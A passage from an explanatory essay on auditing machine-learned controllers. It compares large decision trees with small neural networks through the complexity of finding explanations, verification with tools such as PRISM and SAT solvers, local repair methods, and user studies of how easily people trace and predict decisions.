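For a tree, a program can find the smallest change by working up from the leaves and counting the test results that must flip. For that evening, it assigns 0 flips to the leaves that start the pump and rules out the others. At each test, it compares the count for the branch that the current state follows with the count for the other branch plus one, and keeps the lower number. The pressure test gets 1, because the pressure has to drop to reach leaf A. The tank test gets 0, because a tank at 60% already leads to leaf D. At the root, staying on the high-price side takes 1 flip and switching sides takes 0 + 1, so one flip is enough.

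The program visits each node once. An engineer who wants to compare changes in bars with changes in euros can replace the weight of 1 with other numbers. If a path tests the same variable at several thresholds, the program can instead calculate how much each variable would have to change to reach each leaf.

A neural network has no list of leaves to work through. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can imitate any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, so it can encode any problem that such a circuit can express. All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, but neither trees nor linear models are easier than the other overall. In a linear model, ranking the inputs by their contribution gives the smallest sufficient set directly, but counting completions is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit.

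### Every state at once, and several trees

These questions all start from a single state. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) also considered sets of inputs that are sufficient in every state. In a plant, such a set would show which sensors the controller needs.

A program can find in polynomial time the smallest set of inputs that determines all of a tree's actions, even though finding the smallest set for a single decision is NP-complete. A single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets, any of which could be the smallest, but the policy as a whole has exactly one. The program can therefore remove inputs one at a time, restoring an input if the same values of the remaining inputs could lead to two leaves with different actions.

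In the pump tree, only the pressure separates leaf A from leaf B, only the tank level separates C from D, and only the price separates A from C, so the controller needs all three sensors. A tree with 1,800 leaves has about 1.6 million pairs of leaves, which a computer can easily compare. The order of difficulty is reversed for linear models, where the question can be answered in polynomial time for one decision but is coNP-complete for the whole policy.

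Trees lose much of their advantage when many of them vote on the action. According to Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, even checking a sufficient set is then coNP-complete, and making each tree tiny doesn't help. Fixing the number of trees does help, because a program can then go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree, in polynomial time. This makes all the questions in the table polynomial except finding the smallest sufficient set, which is already hard for a single tree.

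Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves. The random forest that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained for their grid has 100 trees with an average of about 950 leaves, so it could have up to about 10^298 combinations. The number of combinations also multiplies when several controllers share a plant. Five drones with 1,800 leaves each have about 2 × 10^16 combinations. Farooq and Iqbal avoided checking all of these by checking their drones in pairs.

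### Tests that don't matter

Software can also improve the tracing of a single decision. An operator who traces a path will naturally take every test on it as part of the reason, but some of the tests may have no bearing on the outcome. Here is the repaired pump policy, with the tank test moved to the top so that it needs only four leaves:

```
Is the tank at least 95% full?
├─ yes: pump OFF                      (leaf E)
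└─ no:  Is the price above €100 per MWh?
        ├─ no:  pump ON               (leaf F)
        └─ yes: Is the pressure below 3 bar?
                ├─ yes: pump ON       (leaf G)
                └─ no:  pump OFF      (leaf H)
```

At €120 and 2.5 bar with the tank 60% full, the path leads to leaf G. An operator reading the path would see that the tank has room, power is expensive and the pressure is low. The price doesn't affect the decision here, because the pump runs at any price when the pressure is low and the tank has room. An operator who relied on the path alone might expect a different price to change the decision.

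A program finds the tests that matter by comparing the path with every leaf that gives a different action. Only the tank level rules out leaf E, and only the pressure rules out leaf H. The tank level and the pressure therefore form a *sufficient reason*, and the program can leave out the price.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give several methods for computing such reasons in polynomial time. One method drops the inputs on a path one by one, and puts an input back if the remaining ones no longer rule out every leaf with a different outcome. No more inputs can be dropped from the result, but dropping them in another order might have given a shorter reason. Finding the shortest possible reason is the NP-complete problem in the table.

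They found redundant tests even in trees from programs designed to produce the smallest accurate tree. In one such tree, which judges positions in noughts and crosses, a path has five tests but two are enough. They also proved that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree must have paths with redundant tests, and that there can be arbitrarily many of them. The 18-test path in the grid controller might therefore have a much shorter reason, which an operator could read faster. But their experiments measured the length of reasons and the time to compute them, not whether people understand the shorter ones better.

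A short reason can mislead too, because it may be one of many. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that identifies a type of orchid after four tests. Fragrant flowers and a particular growth habit are sufficient for the identification, but so are large flowers, one or two leaves and the same growth habit. For one image of a handwritten digit, the paper reports more than 482 billion sufficient reasons, some of which had little in common.

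They suggest reporting which inputs appear in every reason (for the orchid, the growth habit) and which appear in at least one. A program can compute both lists in polynomial time. It can also quickly list every minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the outcome, which would help an investigator work out what might have prevented a fault.

### Running times and unasked questions

The complexity classes describe the worst case, so they don't give running times. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, built a language for asking questions about trees, including questions that are NP-complete. Their software translates each question into logical formulas and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. It takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of inputs. Solvers can also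 check some small neural networks in practice, despite the high worst-case complexity shown in the table. Conversely, a polynomial-time method that goes through every combination of leaves may be far too slow for five trees.

The classes don't measure human understanding either. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the questions chosen, and they don't present it as the definitive notion of interpretability.

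A more serious limitation is that someone has to think of the property to check. The program finds the fault in leaf A only if someone asks about full tanks. General questions can help because they don't require anyone to suspect a particular fault. Arenas and colleagues put two such questions to a tree with 500 leaves that recognises digits. They asked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the result, and found that adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 was enough. They also asked for the largest change that would make no difference, and found that inverting every pixel of an 8 left the result the same.

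An engineer could do the same for a plant by finding the smallest change for each of a few hundred typical states and investigating any that seem absurdly small. Someone who knows the plant would still have to judge which results are odd.

### Behaviour over time

All of these are *static* checks, which look at one action at a time. A *closed-loop* check combines the tree with a model of the plant to follow the effects of its actions over time. Suppose the tank must never fall below 20%. No leaf shows what the level will be in an hour, so the program needs a model, such as one in which the level drops by ten percentage points an hour while the pump is off. Suppose also that high prices and steady pressure lead the original pump tree to keep the pump off all evening. If the tank is at 60% at six o'clock, the program calculates 20% at ten o'clock and 10% at eleven. The policy breaks the requirement,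 even though every action that evening satisfies the statement about full tanks.

Following one evening doesn't show what happens on other evenings. A stronger method is to find an *invariant set*, a group of states that the system never leaves under the policy once it is inside. For the waterworks, an engineer could try all states with the tank at 20% or more. The program then checks whether one hour under any leaf could take the tank below 20%. Leaf B fails because it can leave the pump off at 25%, and the level then falls to 15%. If every leaf passed, the tank would stay at 20% or above forever, provided the model is right.

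Bastani and colleagues used an invariant set to verify a tree that plays a simplified version of Pong. For a tree that balances a pole, they had to use approximations, and they tried only a few kinds of property.

Farooq and Iqbal checked their much larger drone trees in closed loop, combining them with a model of a 20-by-20 grid. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in such models, to check 18 requirements over runs of 200 steps. Sixteen held, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision among five drones was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The drones caught all three targets in 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and divided up their roles less often than required. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven.

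The safety result is uncertain, partly because when PRISM checked a pair of drones, it represented the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this could put each pair's collision probability off by up to 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could total 1.68 points. They write that the total would be well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 points alone would exceed it. The results also assume that the drones start at random positions, and might not hold if they start close together.

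Verifying the tree also proves very little about the network it copies. The network's collision probability is at most the tree's collision probability plus the number of steps times the rate at which the two disagree. This gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the network itself and saw collisions in 0.2% of runs, which is reassuring but not a proof. If the tree itself flies the drones, the network doesn't need to be checked.

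### Verified but unread

Farooq and Iqbal leave verification of the full trees to software, and suggest that people read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes on the paths towards collisions. If software has verified a policy but nobody has read it, whether it counts as audited depends on what the audit is for.

A program that checks every leaf can determine whether the tree ever runs the pump with a full tank. A person who misreads 2.4% of leaves can't do this as reliably. The program's check takes seconds, so a colleague can repeat it and the engineer can rerun it each time the controller is retrained. People still choose the requirements and judge the counterexamples, the tasks where their knowledge of the plant is most useful. Having someone read all 1,800 leaves as well would take many hours and could create false confidence.

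But an audit should also find faults that nobody has thought of. Ashok and colleagues, for example, found the bug in the cruise-control model by looking at a small tree. A proof that 16 requirements hold also isn't enough for an operator to predict what the controller will do in the next ten minutes, or to decide whether to override it.

Each argument is right about a different kind of audit. Software is better than reading for checking a known requirement across the whole policy, and the number of leaves hardly matters there. People still need something they can read when they are doing an open-ended search or predicting the next action.

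When software checks the tree, people still have to read the assumptions behind the check, including the requirements, the excluded states and the model of the system being controlled. For the drones, these are 18 formulas, the rules of the grid and a table of how neighbouring drones behave in 48 kinds of situation. This is far less to read than 1,800 leaves per drone, but a mistake in it could invalidate the whole result.

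## Large trees compared with small neural networks

If a decision tree is too large to read, a neural network with a few dozen weights might be no worse, since software can check both. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep trees could count as less transparent than fairly compact networks, but he gave no example and did not test the claim with readers. Whether he is right depends on the audit.

Engineers usually choose between a large network and a much smaller tree. The teacher network of Dmitruka and Freivalds has two layers of 256 neurons, and nobody would propose reading it instead of a tree with 100 leaves. But the student in distillation can also be a neural network far smaller than its teacher, so an engineer whose tree has grown to 1,000 leaves could reasonably ask whether a tiny network would be easier to audit.

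### Fifty numbers or a thousand thresholds

Suppose a small network switches a pump on or off using the tank level, electricity price, pressure and water demand. It has two hidden layers of four units each and two output units, which compute scores for "on" and "off". The higher score determines the pump's setting. Each hidden unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output units do the same but keep negative totals. Each of the ten units has four weights and a constant, so the network has 50 parameters.

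Here is the network next to a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves:

| | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to read | 50 weights and constants | 1,023 thresholds |
| Work for one decision | 40 multiplications, 40 additions, 9 comparisons | 10 comparisons |
| Regions of states | at most 256 | 1,024 |
| Rule within a region | a weighted sum of four inputs | one fixed action |

The 256 regions come from the cut-off. A hidden unit is "on" if it passes on its total and "off" if it passes on 0, so eight units have 2^8 = 256 on-off patterns. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so the difference between its two scores is a weighted sum of the inputs. The network is therefore a collection of linear rules, one for each pattern. Some patterns can't occur. For example, when all four units in the first layer are off, the second layer receives only zeros and can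 produce just one of its 16 patterns. Excluding all the impossible patterns lowers the maximum to 163.

The number of patterns grows very quickly. With 16 units in each hidden layer, the network has 386 parameters and up to 2^32 patterns, or about 4.3 billion.

The two models in the table may not be equally good at running the pump. A network this small could copy a policy with a few slanted boundaries, which a tree would need many splits to approximate. The network would probably do badly on a policy with many separate exceptions, which a tree can handle with a leaf for each.

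### Following and predicting decisions

A person could follow a path through the large tree in 45 seconds, assuming 4.5 seconds per test, the rate extrapolated from the animal trees. Computing the network's output takes 89 operations, most of them arithmetic with decimals.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* describes a study in which 930 respondents worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units per layer. They then said what the output would be after a small change to the input. For the regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet one step at a time.

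| Correct answers | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, and the network's 54% was not significantly better. The worksheet for the two-input network has 18 multiplications, fewer than half as many as the pump network needs, yet some people took more than 30 minutes. The comparison may be slightly biased against the network, because some respondents might not have understood the arithmetic and nobody had a blank worksheet for the second question. But the gap is large, and it fits the results of Silva and colleagues, whose 15 readers were also slower with a network.

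The same study counts a path with ten tests as 32 operations, well below the 100 or so at which people consistently failed with networks. So even a tree with 1,024 leaves is probably easier to trace and predict by hand than the 50-parameter network, as long as the tree's paths stay short.

### Finding what would change the action

The network does better here. Suppose that in the current pattern, the score for "on" minus the score for "off" is

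*d* = 0.5 − *t* − 0.6*e* − 0.5*p* + *q*,

where *t* is the tank level, *e* the price, *p* the pressure and *q* the demand, all scaled from 0 to 1. The pump runs when *d* is above 0. If *t* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5, then *d* = −0.1 and the pump is off. It would start if the tank level fell by just over 0.1, the price by 0.17 or the pressure by 0.2, or if demand rose by just over 0.1. Getting the same four answers from the tree could mean searching hundreds of leaves.

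Software would have to supply this formula, because deriving it from the weights takes up to 40 more multiplications. The answers also hold only while the same units stay on. If one of them switches when the tank falls to 0.55, a different rule applies below that level, and the pump may start later than expected or not at all. The formula does not show when this will happen. A computer can find the true smallest change by checking all the patterns, so it matters little at this size that the problem is NP-complete for networks in general.

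Control engineers already work with local formulas like this one. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), written from a control engineer's point of view, approximates a trained network by a linear model around one operating point. It then uses that model to work out how strongly the inputs affect each hidden unit and how strongly each unit affects the output. An engineer could do this for a plant's usual state, but the results might mislead in an emergency, when the plant is far from that state.

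Weights may also make such a change easier for people to find, as they did in the wine trials of Bin Rawshan and colleagues.

### Editing one region

An engineer can change the action at one leaf of a tree without changing the policy in any other region. None of the network's parameters affects only one region. The weight between a second-layer unit and an output matters whenever that unit is on, which happens in half of the 256 patterns, and the constant of an output matters in all of them.

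A fault may also span many leaves. If the pump runs with a full tank, the faulty states could be scattered over hundreds of leaves, and the simplest repair is a new test at the root. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes such a repair to a 32-node tree, written as a program, that plays the video game Seaquest. The player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for this, so the program never learned to bring them to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top that sends the submarine up once it has collected a diver. The share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

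That line overrides everything below it, including any rules for avoiding enemies. An engineer could put the same line in front of a neural network, so the repair depended more on readable inputs than on a readable policy.

A second repair did depend on reading the policy. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.9%, and the program used the paddle's height in one of its six tests. The researchers replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, without retraining the program. It played as well as before, and it no longer did worse against an opponent that stood still after returning the ball.

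With a neural network, the usual repair is to retrain it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, warn that this changes the whole policy and may introduce new failures. Their method, ReachECO, makes local repairs to a special type of controller. Engineers train it much like a neural network, but it divides the states into boxes with one action each, and a logic circuit can reproduce it exactly. The repair works as follows:

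1. Calculate which states the system could reach, one step at a time.
2. If a step could lead to danger, look for a safer action in the box where it starts.
3. If there is none, go back a step and try there. A car may already be going too fast to brake in time, for example.
4. Patch the circuit so that it takes the safer actions in those boxes and behaves as before in all others.
5. Repeat the calculation from the earliest step that the patch could affect.

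The method repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks. Step 5 is just as necessary after an edit to a tree, because the new action can take the plant into states it never used to visit, where an unchanged leaf may be wrong.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents a method for locally patching ordinary networks like the one in the pump example. Each patch covers one faulty linear region, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of such regions. Networks can therefore be edited locally too, but each patch adds to what an operator must read, and a network with 50 parameters would no longer be small after 100 patches.

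### Checking the whole policy

At 4.5 seconds per number, a person could read the network's 50 parameters in about four minutes and the tree's 1,023 thresholds in about 77 minutes. Lipton is right about these two models if only the amount of reading matters. But reading the network's parameters would not tell the person whether the pump ever runs with a full tank. With the tree, they could find out by visiting every leaf, which would take about five hours at the rate used earlier. With the network, they would need a computer to solve a small optimisation problem for each pattern.

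A computer could check either model almost instantly, but the work can grow faster for a network as the models get larger. Doubling the number of leaves in a tree doubles the work, while adding a single hidden unit to a network can double the number of patterns to check.

### Thousands of policies timed by computer

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared trees and small networks on a much larger scale, using a computer in place of human readers. They distilled trained neural controllers for 16 simulated tasks into about 40,000 simpler policies. These were linear policies, trees with axis-parallel splits, trees with oblique splits, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units each. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes.

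They then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs that carry out one operation at a time, as a person would. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores whatever their size, probably because standard software handles many operations at once. They measured the time each program needs to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measurements correspond to Lipton's two readings of simulatability.

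Trees ran faster than neural networks, but networks could be smaller programs than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy best balanced these measures with performance on every task. On both measures, a neural network had the best balance for landing a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander), and a tree had the best balance for Pong. The method reached its limits in games with many inputs. None of the simpler policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 input variables.

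The spacecraft result is the best evidence here that a network can be the better choice, but running time and program size are only proxies for human effort. A computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person finds multiplying harder, so running time probably makes networks look easier to follow than they are. Program size is similarly flawed because a threshold such as "pressure below 3 bar" means something on its own, while a weight in a hidden layer means very little without the others. Kohler and colleagues point out that their measurements agree with earlier user studies, but they tested no readers themselves. Their largest trees also have only 128 nodes, while Lipton's argument should be most convincing for trees with thousands.

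The researchers also measured how long it takes to verify the networks. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in a given range could lead to a given kind of action. They kept the times for questions where the answer was no, since that is the answer people want from a safety check. Verification time rose exponentially as the networks became slower to run and longer to read. They did not time the trees, which need different software, so the results don't show whether a large tree is quicker to verify than a small network.

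### Very small control networks

Some researchers have tried to read small networks directly. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, arranged a network's units on a plane, penalised long connections during training, and then deleted the weakest connections. This reduced a Pong network from 435 parameters to 37, and it still got a perfect score. The smallest Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues reported had 769 nodes. The two studies used different versions of the game, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the network is clearly small. The tree program with six tests is also small, partly because its tests can compare two variables.

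A diagram of the Pong network showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's position, the same flaw as in the tree program. The researchers retrained the network without that input, and it could still win every game. So people can find a real fault by looking at a very small network. But an earlier study had reported this fault in other Pong controllers, so the researchers may have known what to look for.

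They used the same method to train networks to move around a small grid, and separate groups of units formed for each direction of movement. They tested what a group did by disabling it, setting all its weights to −50. In a task where the controller has to reach the right key, disabling one group cut up-and-down moves by 95%. The other group still produced left and right moves, which rose from 49% to 98% of all moves, and the success rate fell from 94% to 35%. The task needed both groups, even though they were fairly separate inside the network.

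This separation also reduced success, which had fallen by about 12% in two of the three tasks and by less than 1% in the third by the time the groups appeared. Soligo and colleagues call their work a preliminary demonstration in simple environments and leave tests with users to future research.

The best-known small control network, described in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), steered a car with 19 control neurons and 253 connections linking them to each other, the inputs and the output. According to IST Austria's press release about the project, *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), the researchers could identify the role of every neuron in any driving decision.

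But the 19 neurons get their input from a second network, which turns the camera image into 32 features. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. An auditor who understood all 19 neurons would still have to trust those features. The control network is also recurrent, so its output depends partly on earlier inputs, and a person can't work out its action from the current image alone. A plant controller that reads a few dozen named sensors wouldn't need a second network to extract features, but its output might still depend on earlier inputs.

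*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) examines single neurons in networks of this kind and identifies one that provides finer control when the car is to the right of the lane's centre. The method interprets a neuron by matching ranges of its output to paths in a decision tree, so the explanation people read is still a tree.

### The case for paths

Ringer and Tokic write that they restrict their work to trees because studies with people have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite Freitas's position paper and Lipton's essay, but Lipton's essay contains no experiment and is the source of the doubt about deep trees. The results from the 930 respondents would have supported this claim better, at least for small models.

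A better argument for trees doesn't depend on their size. If a tree runs the plant, the path to a leaf is a faithful and complete reason for the action, because the controller applied those tests and used nothing else. An investigator can take ten logged tests to someone who knows the pumps but has never seen a decision tree, and ask whether each one makes sense. Lipton supports this, noting that each node of a tree might have a plain-text description. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, point out that single neurons rarely mean much in isolation.

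This is a strong argument for tracing, though some tests on a path may be redundant. However, a traced path reveals little about the rest of the policy.

A small network can also provide a faithful and complete reason for each action. In the pump network, the first eight comparisons determine which hidden units are on, and the ninth compares the scores. Given the results of the earlier comparisons, each comparison tests a weighted sum of the four inputs. The network is therefore equivalent to an oblique tree with nine tests on every path and at most 512 leaves. The reason for any action is a list of nine tests, each with up to four weights and a constant.

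Most operators could judge whether a test like "pressure below 3 bar" makes sense, but few could judge nine such weighted sums. A tree is therefore easier to trace largely because it tests one familiar variable at a time. A designer who shrinks a tree by replacing those tests with long weighted sums loses much of that advantage.

A network can also be trained so that a small tree can imitate it. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) does this by repeatedly fitting a tree to the network's predictions and penalising the network when the tree needs many tests per case on average. The network then learns a policy that is easier to explain. But the tree's paths show exactly how control decisions are made only if the tree, not the network, runs the plant.
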